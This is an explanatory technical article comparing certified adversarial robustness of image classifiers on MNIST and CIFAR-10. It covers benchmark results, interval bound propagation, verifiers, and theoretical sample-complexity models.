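# Why certified robustness is harder to obtain on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST

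## The two datasets, the permitted perturbations and what a certificate proves

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A change to the picture too small for a person to notice can turn even an accurate network's correct answer into a wrong one. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A classifier is robust on an image if no alteration below a stated size changes its correct answer, and it is certifiably robust if there is also a mathematical proof of this.

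Much of the research on certified robustness uses two small public image datasets: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs. Certified accuracy is much higher on MNIST. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) retrained networks with six certified training methods under equal conditions. The best method certified almost 94% of the MNIST test images against changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 the best figure was about 35%, against changes roughly a tenth as large. The gap in ordinary accuracy is much smaller. The same type of network, trained without regard to robustness, correctly classified 99.5% of the MNIST test images and 91.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

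The gap in certified robustness is hard to explain because MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in many ways at once, including pixel values, image size, colour and the variety of pictures within a class. Any of these differences could cause the gap, and so could the proof process.

### The datasets

MNIST consists of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, with one grey value per pixel, or 784 values in all. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that the original scans were pure black and white. The compilers shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, and the only greys come from anti-aliasing, which softens jagged edges during resizing. They then shifted each digit to put its centre of mass in the middle of the frame.

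An MNIST image is a single shape of standard size, in a standard place, on an empty background, so even crude comparisons of pixels are informative. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares a new image with the training images pixel by pixel and copies the label of the closest ones. LeCun and his co-authors list error rates of 3 to 5% for this method.

Resizing the MNIST images added few grey pixels. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or exactly 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, which is about 47 of the 784 pixels.

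CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists its ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 1,000 test images of each. The photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, and every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image contains 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 values, nearly four times as many as an MNIST digit. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, plotted the distribution of pixel values in both datasets and found that CIFAR-10's values form a continuous spectrum, while MNIST's are closer to binary.

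The photographs came from web searches, and nobody aligned the objects in them. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) reproduces the instructions given to the labellers, which asked for unusual viewpoints and some cluttered backgrounds, and allowed partly hidden objects. Two pictures of a cat may have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel. The two training sets are of similar size, so any shortage of data on CIFAR-10 would be relative to this variety. Krizhevsky also found that each pixel is strongly correlated with its neighbours, so the 3,072 values in an image carry less information than 3,072 independent values would.

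### Measuring a perturbation

Write an image as a list x of d numbers, where d, the input dimension, is 784 or 3,072. A perturbation δ is another list of the same length, and the altered image is x + δ. To say that a perturbation is small, one needs a measure of its size, or norm. Two are in common use:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

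The perturbation radius, written ε (epsilon), is the maximum size of a perturbation. Under an L-infinity limit, every value may change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others, so the permitted images form a d-dimensional cube around x. Under an L2 limit, they form a ball, and a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others.

The same radius allows different perturbations under the L-infinity and L2 norms. Changing one pixel by 0.3 gives a perturbation of size 0.3 in both norms. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 keeps the L-infinity size at 0.3 but raises the L2 size to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. In general, the L2 size lies between the L-infinity size and √d times that size, where d is the number of pixel values, so any conversion between the norms depends on d. Robustness in one norm also need not carry over to the other. *Towards the first adversarially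 robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) describes an L-infinity defence that remained highly susceptible to L2 perturbations.

For L-infinity, researchers usually test MNIST at radii of 0.1 and 0.3, and CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255. The CIFAR-10 radii are written as fractions of 255 because image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A radius of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight brightness steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 2/255 allows about 0.008. The MNIST radius of 0.3 equals 76.5 steps, about 9.6 times the larger CIFAR-10 radius, and 0.1 is 12.75 times the smaller one. These radii are conventions, chosen separately for each dataset. Certified accuracy is lower on CIFAR-10 even though the radius is much smaller, so the percentages alone understate the gap between the two datasets.

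### Clean, adversarial and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share on which it is both correct and robust. Researchers normally can't measure true robust accuracy directly for a large network, because the permitted cube contains too many images to try, so they find upper and lower bounds on it.

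The estimate from above is adversarial accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried. An attack is a search for a permitted perturbation that produces a wrong answer. In the most familiar one, projected gradient descent (PGD), the search starts at a random point in the permitted set and moves step by step in the direction that increases the network's error, returning to the set whenever a step leads outside it. If the search succeeds, the network is certainly not robust on that image. If it fails, a better search might still have succeeded. Adversarial accuracy can therefore be too high as an estimate of true robustness, but never too low. (Usage varies a little. Mao and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as the truly robust share, but they too measure it with attacks, so their figures are also upper estimates.)

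Certified accuracy gives the estimate from below. It counts the test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof of robustness at the stated radius exists. For many networks the proof comes from a verifier, a separate program which, in the definition that Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give, either establishes that the network is robust on an image or returns the answer "unknown". A valid proof is never wrong about robustness, but proofs may be missing. The quantities thus always stand in the same order:

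certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

Ten imaginary test images show how the numbers come apart.

| Images | Answer on the unaltered image | Attack | Correct and truly robust? | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | correct | finds no error | yes | proof |
| 5 and 6 | correct | finds no error | yes | unknown |
| 7 | correct | finds no error | no | unknown |
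| 8 and 9 | correct | finds an error | no | unknown |
| 10 | wrong | not needed | no | proof that the answer is stable |

Clean accuracy is 90%, adversarial accuracy is 70% and certified accuracy is 40%. True robust accuracy is 60%, but a researcher who has only the attack and the verifier knows only that it is between 40% and 70%. The adversarial figure is too high because the attack missed a harmful perturbation of image 7.

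Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate proves an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong, as image 10 illustrates. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because test images come with correct labels, but there are no labels to check against when the network is in use.

Another limit is that, at large radii, a permitted change may alter what the image shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a simple MNIST model that tolerates L-infinity changes of up to roughly 0.5. Some altered digits looked like a different digit to a person, but the model still gave its original answer with high confidence. A certificate for that answer would be valid even though a person would judge the answer wrong. A larger certified radius is therefore not automatically a better result, even on MNIST.

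### Two ways a certificate can fail

The verifier in the example returned "unknown" for images 5 to 9. The network was not robust on images 7, 8 and 9, so no verifier could have proved that it was. The network was robust on images 5 and 6, but the verifier was too weak to prove it.

The second failure arises from how a verifier bounds the differences between a network's class scores. Let f_y be the score of the correct class y and f_i the score of another class i. The network is robust if f_i − f_y remains below zero for every other class and every permitted perturbation. A typical verifier calculates an upper bound on this difference and issues a certificate if the bound is negative. Suppose the largest value the difference can reach is −0.2, so the network is robust. If the verifier's bound is +0.1, because its calculation allowed for combinations of values that no permitted image can produce,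 it does not issue a certificate.

Tighter bounds take more computation. A complete verifier can in principle settle every case by finding either a proof of robustness or a perturbation that changes the answer. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, this problem is NP-complete, so no known method keeps the running time manageable in the worst case as networks grow. Relaxed verifiers replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler one, which makes them faster but leaves more images undecided. The leading verifiers combine the two approaches and stop at a time limit, so some images go uncertified only because time ran out.

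How a network was trained has a great influence on which failure occurs. In adversarial training, the training images themselves are perturbed ones found by an attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, write the aim as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x′) ]

Here θ is the network's adjustable parameters, and the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner part searches for the permitted version of each image with the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. PGD solves the inner part only approximately. The loss it finds may be lower than the true maximum, so training with PGD doesn't guarantee robustness, nor does it favour networks whose robustness is easy to prove. Certified training does favour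 such networks, because it replaces the inner part with a calculated upper bound on the loss, or with a mixture of such a bound and an attack.

Mao and colleagues tested both kinds of training on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. Their PGD-trained network had an adversarial accuracy of 72.41%, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, so they record its certified accuracy as approximately zero. Ten images are weak evidence for that figure, because a verifier able to certify a quarter of the whole test set would still certify none of ten about one time in eighteen. Even so, the certified accuracy is clearly far below 72%. With interval bound propagation, a method of certified training, adversarial accuracy was 56.10% and certified accuracy was 55.99%, which leaves only about 11 images in 10,000 undecided.

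The second network has almost no gap between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, yet attacks succeed against it more often than against the first. When a network is trained to be provable, a weak verifier may reduce its actual robustness instead of leaving a visible gap.

The shortfall on CIFAR-10 could therefore have two sources: networks that are not robust on the photographs, or proofs that fail to establish the robustness they have. There is good evidence that weak proofs are not the only cause. For networks trained with PGD, Ding and colleagues cite adversarial accuracies, measured without a verifier, of 89.3% on MNIST at 0.3 and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Adversarial accuracy can only overestimate robust accuracy, so the CIFAR-10 network was wrong or not robust on at least 54% of the images, and even a perfect verifier could not have certified those. These figures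 are several years old and cover only one way of training, so they don't show what a better network could achieve.

### Three families of certificate

Certificates come from three main families of methods. Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, limits on what a network can output over all permitted perturbations. A Lipschitz network has a built-in limit on how fast its output can change, so the winning class's lead over the runner-up gives a radius within which the prediction cannot change. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote. Its certificate holds with high probability, while those of the other two families hold with certainty.

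## One network trained for certificates on both datasets

Bound propagation offers the most direct comparison between MNIST and CIFAR-10 because Mao and colleagues used it in CTBENCH to train the same network design, CNN7, on both datasets. CNN7 has seven convolutional and fully connected layers and more than ten million parameters. For the proofs, they used one verifier, MN-BaB, which ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each image that two quicker methods had failed to certify.

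Some training conditions differed between the datasets. The researchers tuned each method separately for each dataset and radius. They trained for 160 or 240 passes through the training images on CIFAR-10, compared with 70 on MNIST. They also randomly flipped and cropped the CIFAR-10 photographs to add variety. If these choices favour either dataset, it is probably CIFAR-10, so they are unlikely to explain its lower certified accuracy.

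### Interval bound propagation

All the certified training methods in the benchmark build on interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP starts from the interval of permitted values for each pixel. From these it calculates an interval for every unit in the first layer, then for every unit in the second, and so on up to the class scores. Each interval has a centre μ and a radius r, which is half its width. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b, the calculation, as set out in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), is:

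new μ = Wμ + b

new r = |W| r

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights in W. IBP applies a ReLU to both ends of its input interval.

A very small network shows how the intervals become too wide. Its input is an "image" of two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and the perturbation radius is 0.1. The first layer has two units, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The second layer computes the correct class's lead over the only other class, a − b − 0.5. The network is robust on this image if the lead stays above zero.

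| Quantity | Centre | Radius | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| a | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Lead | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The intervals for a and b are exact, but the interval for the lead is twice as wide as the true range and extends below zero. So IBP can't certify the image, even though the network is robust on it. The lower limit of −0.1 combines the lowest value of a, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest value of b, which requires x₁ = 0.7. No image satisfies both conditions, but IBP keeps only the ends of each interval and doesn't track that a and b depend on the same pixels.

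At radius ε, the true minimum of the lead is 0.3 − 2ε, while IBP's lower limit is 0.3 − 4ε. The network is robust at every radius below 0.15, but IBP can certify it only below 0.075.

In a real network, a unit's interval widens with the combined size of its weights, and a first-layer unit adds up three values per pixel for a colour photograph instead of one. The excess width also accumulates across layers, and Mao and colleagues cite earlier findings that it grows exponentially with the network's depth.

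Training can remove much of this excess, because different weights may compute the same function. In the example, the lead equals 2x₂ − 0.5 for every permitted image. A network with a single first-layer unit, ReLU(2x₂), could compute the same lead, and IBP would then find its exact range, 0.1 to 0.5. Training with IBP favours weights like these, but it also rules out many functions that an unrestricted network could use.

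Mao and colleagues measure the strength of this restriction as propagation tightness, the radius of the exact range divided by the radius of the IBP interval. In the example, tightness is 0.5 for the original network and 1 for the simpler one. For real networks, they estimate it with a local linear approximation.

### How the training methods differ

Plain IBP training takes the lowest lead over each rival class that the intervals allow, and calculates the loss from those leads. The true worst case can't be any lower, so the result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Training starts with a radius of zero and raises it gradually to keep the process stable. The other methods change how the loss is calculated:

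- CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the intervals inside the network but bounds the final scores with a tighter method, CROWN, which expresses each bound as a linear function of the inputs. In the example, linear bounds would preserve the fact that a − b equals 2x₂ and give the exact range.
- SABR runs a PGD attack to find a harmful image in the permitted cube, then applies IBP to a smaller cube around it. The radius of the smaller cube is a chosen fraction λ of ε, so the intervals are narrower, but the loss no longer covers every permitted image.
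- TAPS splits the network in two. IBP bounds the outputs of the first part, and a PGD attack searches within those bounds for the values that do most harm in the second part. IBP overestimates the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's smaller cube.
- MTL-IBP calculates both losses and takes a weighted average: loss = (1 − τ) × PGD loss + τ × IBP loss, where τ lies between 0 and 1.

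With SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP, the training loss may be lower than the true worst case. The certificates are still valid because the verifier checks the finished network separately, but a strong verifier becomes more important. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP alone certified 54.22% of the test images for the network trained with plain IBP, and MN-BaB certified 55.99%. For the MTL-IBP network, IBP alone certified 0.62% and MN-BaB certified 64.41%. The stronger verifier helped mainly by allowing less restrictive training.

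Training had to be more restrictive at larger radii. The best value of τ was 0.02 for MNIST at 0.1 and 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but 0.5 for both MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Similarly, SABR's smaller cube had 40% of the full radius on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radii, but 80% and 70% at the larger ones. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 thus needed about as much emphasis on IBP as MNIST did at a radius almost ten times larger, and it lost far more accuracy in exchange.

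### Results on three datasets

Mao and colleagues also tested on TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel colour photographs in 200 classes. The table gives percentages of test images for PGD training, plain IBP, and whichever method had the highest certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Training method | Clean | Certified | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 99.47 | about 0 | 98.97 |
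| | IBP | 98.87 | 98.26 | 98.27 |
| | TAPS | 99.16 | 98.52 | 98.58 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43 | about 0 | 93.83 |
| | IBP | 98.54 | 93.80 | 94.30 |
| | TAPS | 98.56 | 93.95 | 94.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 |
| | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 |
| | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |
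| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78 | about 0 | 33.16 |
| | IBP | 26.77 | 19.82 | 19.84 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 27.73 | 28.49 |

An MNIST certificate at radius 0.1 also holds at every smaller radius, including 8/255, so the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results can be compared at 8/255. At that radius, certified accuracy on MNIST is at least 98.52%, which is at least 63 percentage points higher than on CIFAR-10.

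At the larger radii, the choice of method made little difference. On MNIST at 0.3, all six certified methods finished between 93.64% and 93.95%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, five of the six finished between 35.11% and 35.41%, and CROWN-IBP reached 32.59%. When the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 training from three random starting points, results for a single method had a standard deviation of up to 0.62 points, so the gaps between the leading five are too small to rank them reliably. The newer methods clearly improved on plain IBP only at 2/255, by up to eight points.

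Poor tuning doesn't explain the gap either. Better settings and a corrected implementation raised IBP's certified accuracy from the published 93.10% to 93.80% on MNIST at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they raised it from 52.85% to 55.99% at 2/255, but only from 34.97% to 35.28% at 8/255.

The networks also tended to fail on the same images. At 8/255, all six failed to certify 5,206 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and all six certified 2,268. If their failures had been independent, those numbers would have been about 766 and 18. On MNIST at 0.3, all six failed to certify only 452 images. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image may have its own level of difficulty. However, the six methods all rely on IBP and the networks share one design, so the overlap could also reflect a common weakness.

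TinyImageNet is a useful third case, but it differs from CIFAR-10 in too many ways for a controlled comparison. Its images have four times as many pixels, and it has twenty times as many classes, with only 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. It is also hard without any perturbation, since a network with standard training classified only 47.96% of the images correctly. Certified accuracy at 1/255 was 58% of that figure. The equivalent share is 71% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 39% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 94% for MNIST at 0.3. Among the colour datasets, a modest increase in radius can therefore matter more than a much harder classification task.

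### Breaking down the gap

Three successive losses separate the four kinds of accuracy. Certified training lowers clean accuracy below that of a network trained in the standard way, attacks then cause errors on some of the images still classified correctly, and the verifier fails to prove robustness on a few more. The next table gives these losses in percentage points for the method with the highest certified accuracy in each setting.

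| | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, standard training | 99.50 | 99.50 | 91.27 | 91.27 | 47.96 |
| Clean accuracy lost in certified training | 0.34 | 0.94 | 12.45 | 36.99 | 11.99 |
| Lost to attacks | 0.58 | 3.90 | 11.13 | 18.26 | 7.48 |
| No attack succeeded, but no proof | 0.06 | 0.71 | 3.28 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
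| Certified accuracy | 98.52 | 93.95 | 64.41 | 35.41 | 27.73 |

Certified accuracy is 58.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 than on MNIST at 0.3. About 8 of those points were already present under standard training. Certified training reduces clean accuracy more on CIFAR-10, which accounts for about 36 points, and attacks succeed more often there, which accounts for about 14. Inputs that withstand the attacks but lack a proof do not add to the gap, since they lower certified accuracy slightly more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

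A perfect verifier could have raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by at most 0.61 percentage points, and by less if the attacks missed any adversarial examples. A second verifier, OVAL, gave a different result from MN-BaB on only 9 of the 10,000 images at this radius. For these networks, the shortfall on CIFAR-10 comes from training rather than verification.

The 37-point loss of clean accuracy is harder to interpret, because reducing it might not raise certified accuracy. At 8/255, the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy was 78.71%, some 24 points above that of the MTL-IBP network, but its adversarial accuracy was almost the same, at 35.93% against 36.02%. An attack could overturn nearly all of its additional correct answers. Much of the clean accuracy that certified training loses on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to be on images that this network design wouldn't have classified robustly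 anyway.

More recent results on TinyImageNet are similar. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports a network with a clean accuracy of 43.78%, almost eight points higher than that of the best certified network in CTBENCH. Its certified accuracy of 27.88% is only 0.15 points higher.

Requiring a proof could still reduce robustness indirectly, by forcing the network to have weights that are easy to bound. Networks trained without the requirement show how large this effect could be. EDAC, a newer method of adversarial training that Mao and colleagues included for comparison, reached an adversarial accuracy of 42.48% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Even a perfect verifier could not certify more than that for the EDAC network, so its certified accuracy would still be at least 51 points below the MNIST figure. Provability therefore accounts for at most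 about 7 of the 58.5 points when the alternative is EDAC. This limit applies only to this network design and training method, and larger adversarially trained networks resist attacks on CIFAR-10 far better.

### Why the verifier fails on adversarially trained networks

Verifiers certify almost nothing for adversarially trained networks on either dataset. CTBENCH's evidence for both datasets comes from only ten test images per network. De Palma used a larger sample for CIFAR-10, running a verifier for up to 600 seconds on each of the first 500 test images. He certified 1.2% of them at 2/255 and none at 8/255. The networks' adversarial accuracies on the full test set were 73.26% and 41.62%, respectively.

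This isn't true of every adversarially trained network. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, De Palma certified 17.4% of the first 500 images for such a network, while Mao and colleagues certified none of ten for theirs. If the true rate were 17.4%, a sample of ten would contain no certified image about one time in seven, so the two results are compatible.

The difficulty comes from unstable ReLU units, whose interval includes both negative and positive values. Some permitted images switch such a unit on and others switch it off. Complete verifiers like MN-BaB handle an unstable unit by splitting the problem into two cases, on and off, and the number of combinations can double with every split. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable units by feeding each network randomly perturbed images. On MNIST at 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable units as EDAC. In the certified networks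 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 1% to 3.4% of units were unstable.

A network can also become easy to verify if training permanently switches units off, but this leaves less of the network available for classification. On MNIST at 0.3, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more units active than plain IBP did. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods activated more units at the larger radius, although the adversarially trained networks did. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that certified training doesn't yet use the network's capacity well at large radii. The evidence is correlational and doesn't establish how much the inactive units reduce certified accuracy.

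At the smaller radius on both datasets, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest propagation tightness, meaning the loosest IBP bounds, so less restriction was consistently better. This relationship did not hold at the larger radii, where all the networks had much tighter bounds and a strict limit on the weights seems unavoidable. Such a limit lowers accuracy more on CIFAR-10, likely because a heavily restricted network can still tell digits apart but can't separate cats from dogs nearly as well. CTBENCH doesn't test that explanation directly.

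### Resistance to attacks

Certified training sometimes protects better against attacks than adversarial training, even though adversarial training targets attacks directly. On MNIST at 0.3, adversarial accuracy was 94.30% for plain IBP and 94.66% for TAPS, compared with 93.83% for PGD training. Even on MNIST, however, EDAC outperformed all the certified methods at 0.3, with 95.02%, and PGD training outperformed them all at 0.1.

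On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the advantage disappeared. Plain IBP was 16 points behind PGD training, and MTL-IBP, the best of the certified methods, was almost 5 points behind. At 8/255, IBP (35.48%), PGD (35.93%) and SABR (36.11%) were too close to rank, and EDAC was more than six points ahead of all three.

In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found a clearer success on CIFAR-10, where plain IBP withstood attacks at large radii better than training with a ten-step PGD attack did. Certified training compared better when they used shallower networks and trained for longer, which fits the fact that IBP's errors tend to grow with depth.

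They also found that networks trained against PGD with more steps had a lower IBP loss, so stronger adversarial training produced tighter intervals even though it didn't calculate any. This helps explain why IBP can be a useful substitute for an attack during training, although De Palma and colleagues note that the best adversarial accuracy on image benchmarks is often much higher than the best certified accuracy. IBP's success against attacks therefore extends to CIFAR-10, but there it depends on a large radius and a fairly weak competitor.

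### Better certificates outside the benchmark

Research since CTBENCH has improved the results at 2/255 but hardly changed those for IBP-based methods at 8/255. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that reporting a single result per method is misleading, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They ran 300 trials per method and setting to find the best combinations of the two. At 2/255, SABR improved by more than one point on both measures, and CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of clean accuracy. At 8/255, the search found better clean accuracy but often no better certified accuracy, and the oldest methods remained competitive with the newest.

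Their study gives further evidence that verification is not the main obstacle, since cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change the set of best combinations.

Kaulen and colleagues criticise the common practice, which CTBENCH also follows, of choosing settings by looking at results on the test images. When they instead set aside a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images for choosing settings, every method did worse on the test set. Some of the decline may come from training on fewer images, but published certified accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

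De Palma designed CC-Dist to combine the strengths of adversarial and certified training. The method trains a network to reproduce the internal representation of each image from an adversarially trained network of the same design, while an IBP-based loss keeps the new network verifiable. Over six runs at 2/255, this raised average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% and clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point, but certified accuracy showed no statistically clear change, staying at 35%.

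The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in De Palma's comparison comes from a different kind of network. In an L-infinity-distance network, each unit stores a list of numbers and outputs the L-infinity distance between that list and its input. If no input value changes by more than ε, the distance can't change by more than ε either. The same limit holds through all the layers, whatever the stored numbers are. The correct class's score can therefore fall by at most ε and any other class's score can rise by at most ε, so a lead of more than 2ε over every other class is enough for a certificate. SortNet generalises this design by sorting the differences and taking a weighted sum of them instead of using only the largest.

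The following table compares the approaches on CIFAR-10. For adaptive randomized smoothing, Mao and colleagues quote published results at several noise levels. Of these, the table gives the highest certified accuracy at each radius.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP (CTBENCH) | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-Dist, first of six runs | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
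| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| Adaptive randomized smoothing | 65.47 | 51.98 | 39.86 | 14.57 |

SortNet is almost 8 points behind CC-Dist in certified accuracy at 2/255 but about 5 points ahead at 8/255, with nearly the same clean accuracy. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius, and adds that generated training images raise SortNet's result further. Some of the shortfall in CTBENCH is therefore due to IBP and ReLU networks rather than to CIFAR-10. Even with SortNet, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is more than 53 points below the MNIST result at 0.3.

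## Why nearly black-and-white pixels make robustness easier to learn

The CTBENCH results indicate that the shortfall on CIFAR-10 arises in training, but they don't explain why training works so much better on MNIST. Schmidt and colleagues proposed in 2018 that robustness requires far more training examples than ordinary accuracy does, unless nearly every pixel is black or white.

An adversarially trained MNIST network classified about 90% of test images correctly under attack, not far below its result on the training images. A larger wide residual network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, withstood attacks on essentially all of its training images but on only 47% of the test images. This difference of about 50 percentage points is called the robust generalization gap. The CIFAR-10 network could still recognise most new photographs when they were not attacked, with an accuracy of about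 87% on clean test images.

A network that is robust on all its training images is evidently large enough to fit them. A network can, however, be too small for robust training. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that very small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. The CIFAR-10 network was well above that size, so the supply of training images remained a possible limit on its robustness.

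To find out how many examples robustness requires, Schmidt and colleagues analysed two artificial kinds of data. Each has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and each example x is a list of d numbers. A hidden list θ describes the typical member of class +1, and −θ describes the typical member of class −1. The learner trains on n labelled examples and then classifies new ones.

### The Gaussian model

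In the Gaussian model, every entry of an example is the class's typical value plus random noise from a bell curve:

x = yθ + noise with standard deviation σ in each entry

The length of θ is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise may be much larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4).

If d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1, a single entry of an example has the correct sign only 58% of the time. The learner can still classify well after seeing one example. It multiplies that example by its label to get a list of weights w, then scores a new example x by adding up wᵢxᵢ over all 10,000 entries. The noise largely cancels in the sum. The answer is wrong when the score multiplied by the true label is negative, which almost never happens because that product averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550.

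An attacker who may change every entry by ε does the most damage by pushing each one against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Weights taken from one example have an average size of about 4 and are mostly noise. Only the part that comes from θ helps to classify, but the attacker can exploit the whole weight. Averaging several examples removes some of the noise and leaves the attacker less to exploit. The next table shows the effect for ε = 0.25.

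| Examples averaged | Average score, no attack | Loss to the attack | Average score under attack | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,170 | −170 | 2,550 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5,380 | 4,620 | 1,350 |
| 25 | 10,000 | 2,920 | 7,080 | 710 |

When trained on one example, the classifier is nearly perfect on unaltered data but wrong about half the time under attack. Training on four examples makes it reliable in both cases.

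Schmidt and colleagues proved the general version. In the noisiest setting they allow, where σ is a constant times d^(1/4), the number of examples needed for robustness satisfies

c × ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ × ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. The upper limit holds for radii up to 1/4, and below about d^(−1/4)/4 a single example is enough even under attack.

The upper limit comes from the averaging method in the table. Averaging n examples divides the variance of the noise in the weights, σ², by n. Since σ² is proportional to √d, n has to grow in proportion to √d to keep the variance after averaging constant.

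The lower limit applies to every possible learner, including neural networks of any size. After n noisy examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a list m. If no entry of m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from every example of class +1 and add it to every example of class −1. Given what the learner knows, the two classes then look alike, so the same attack makes any classifier wrong on half of the examples on average. With few examples, the entries of m are small because so little data supports only a cautious estimate. The limit includes a logarithm because the attack works only if even the largest of the d entries is at most ε.

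### The Bernoulli model

The Bernoulli model imitates black-and-white images. Every entry of θ and of each example is exactly +1 or −1. Each entry of an example matches the corresponding entry of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is small.

With d = 10,000 again and τ = 0.1, each entry matches 60% of the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, because using it as the list of weights gives an average score of 400 with a standard deviation of about 100. But all the weights have size 1, so an attacker who changes every entry by only 0.04 reduces that average to zero. Even if the learner knew θ exactly, the score would average 2,000, and a change of 0.2 per entry would cancel it. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no linear classifier, meaning one that uses a weighted sum like this, can be robust at radii above 3τ. At smaller radii of the same order as τ, linear classifiers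 need about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, as in the Gaussian model.

Rounding the input removes any perturbation smaller than 1. The classifier first replaces every non-negative entry with +1 and every negative entry with −1. This recovers the original example, because the perturbation is too small to change any entry's sign. One training example is therefore enough for robustness as well. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the equivalent limit is a radius of 0.5.

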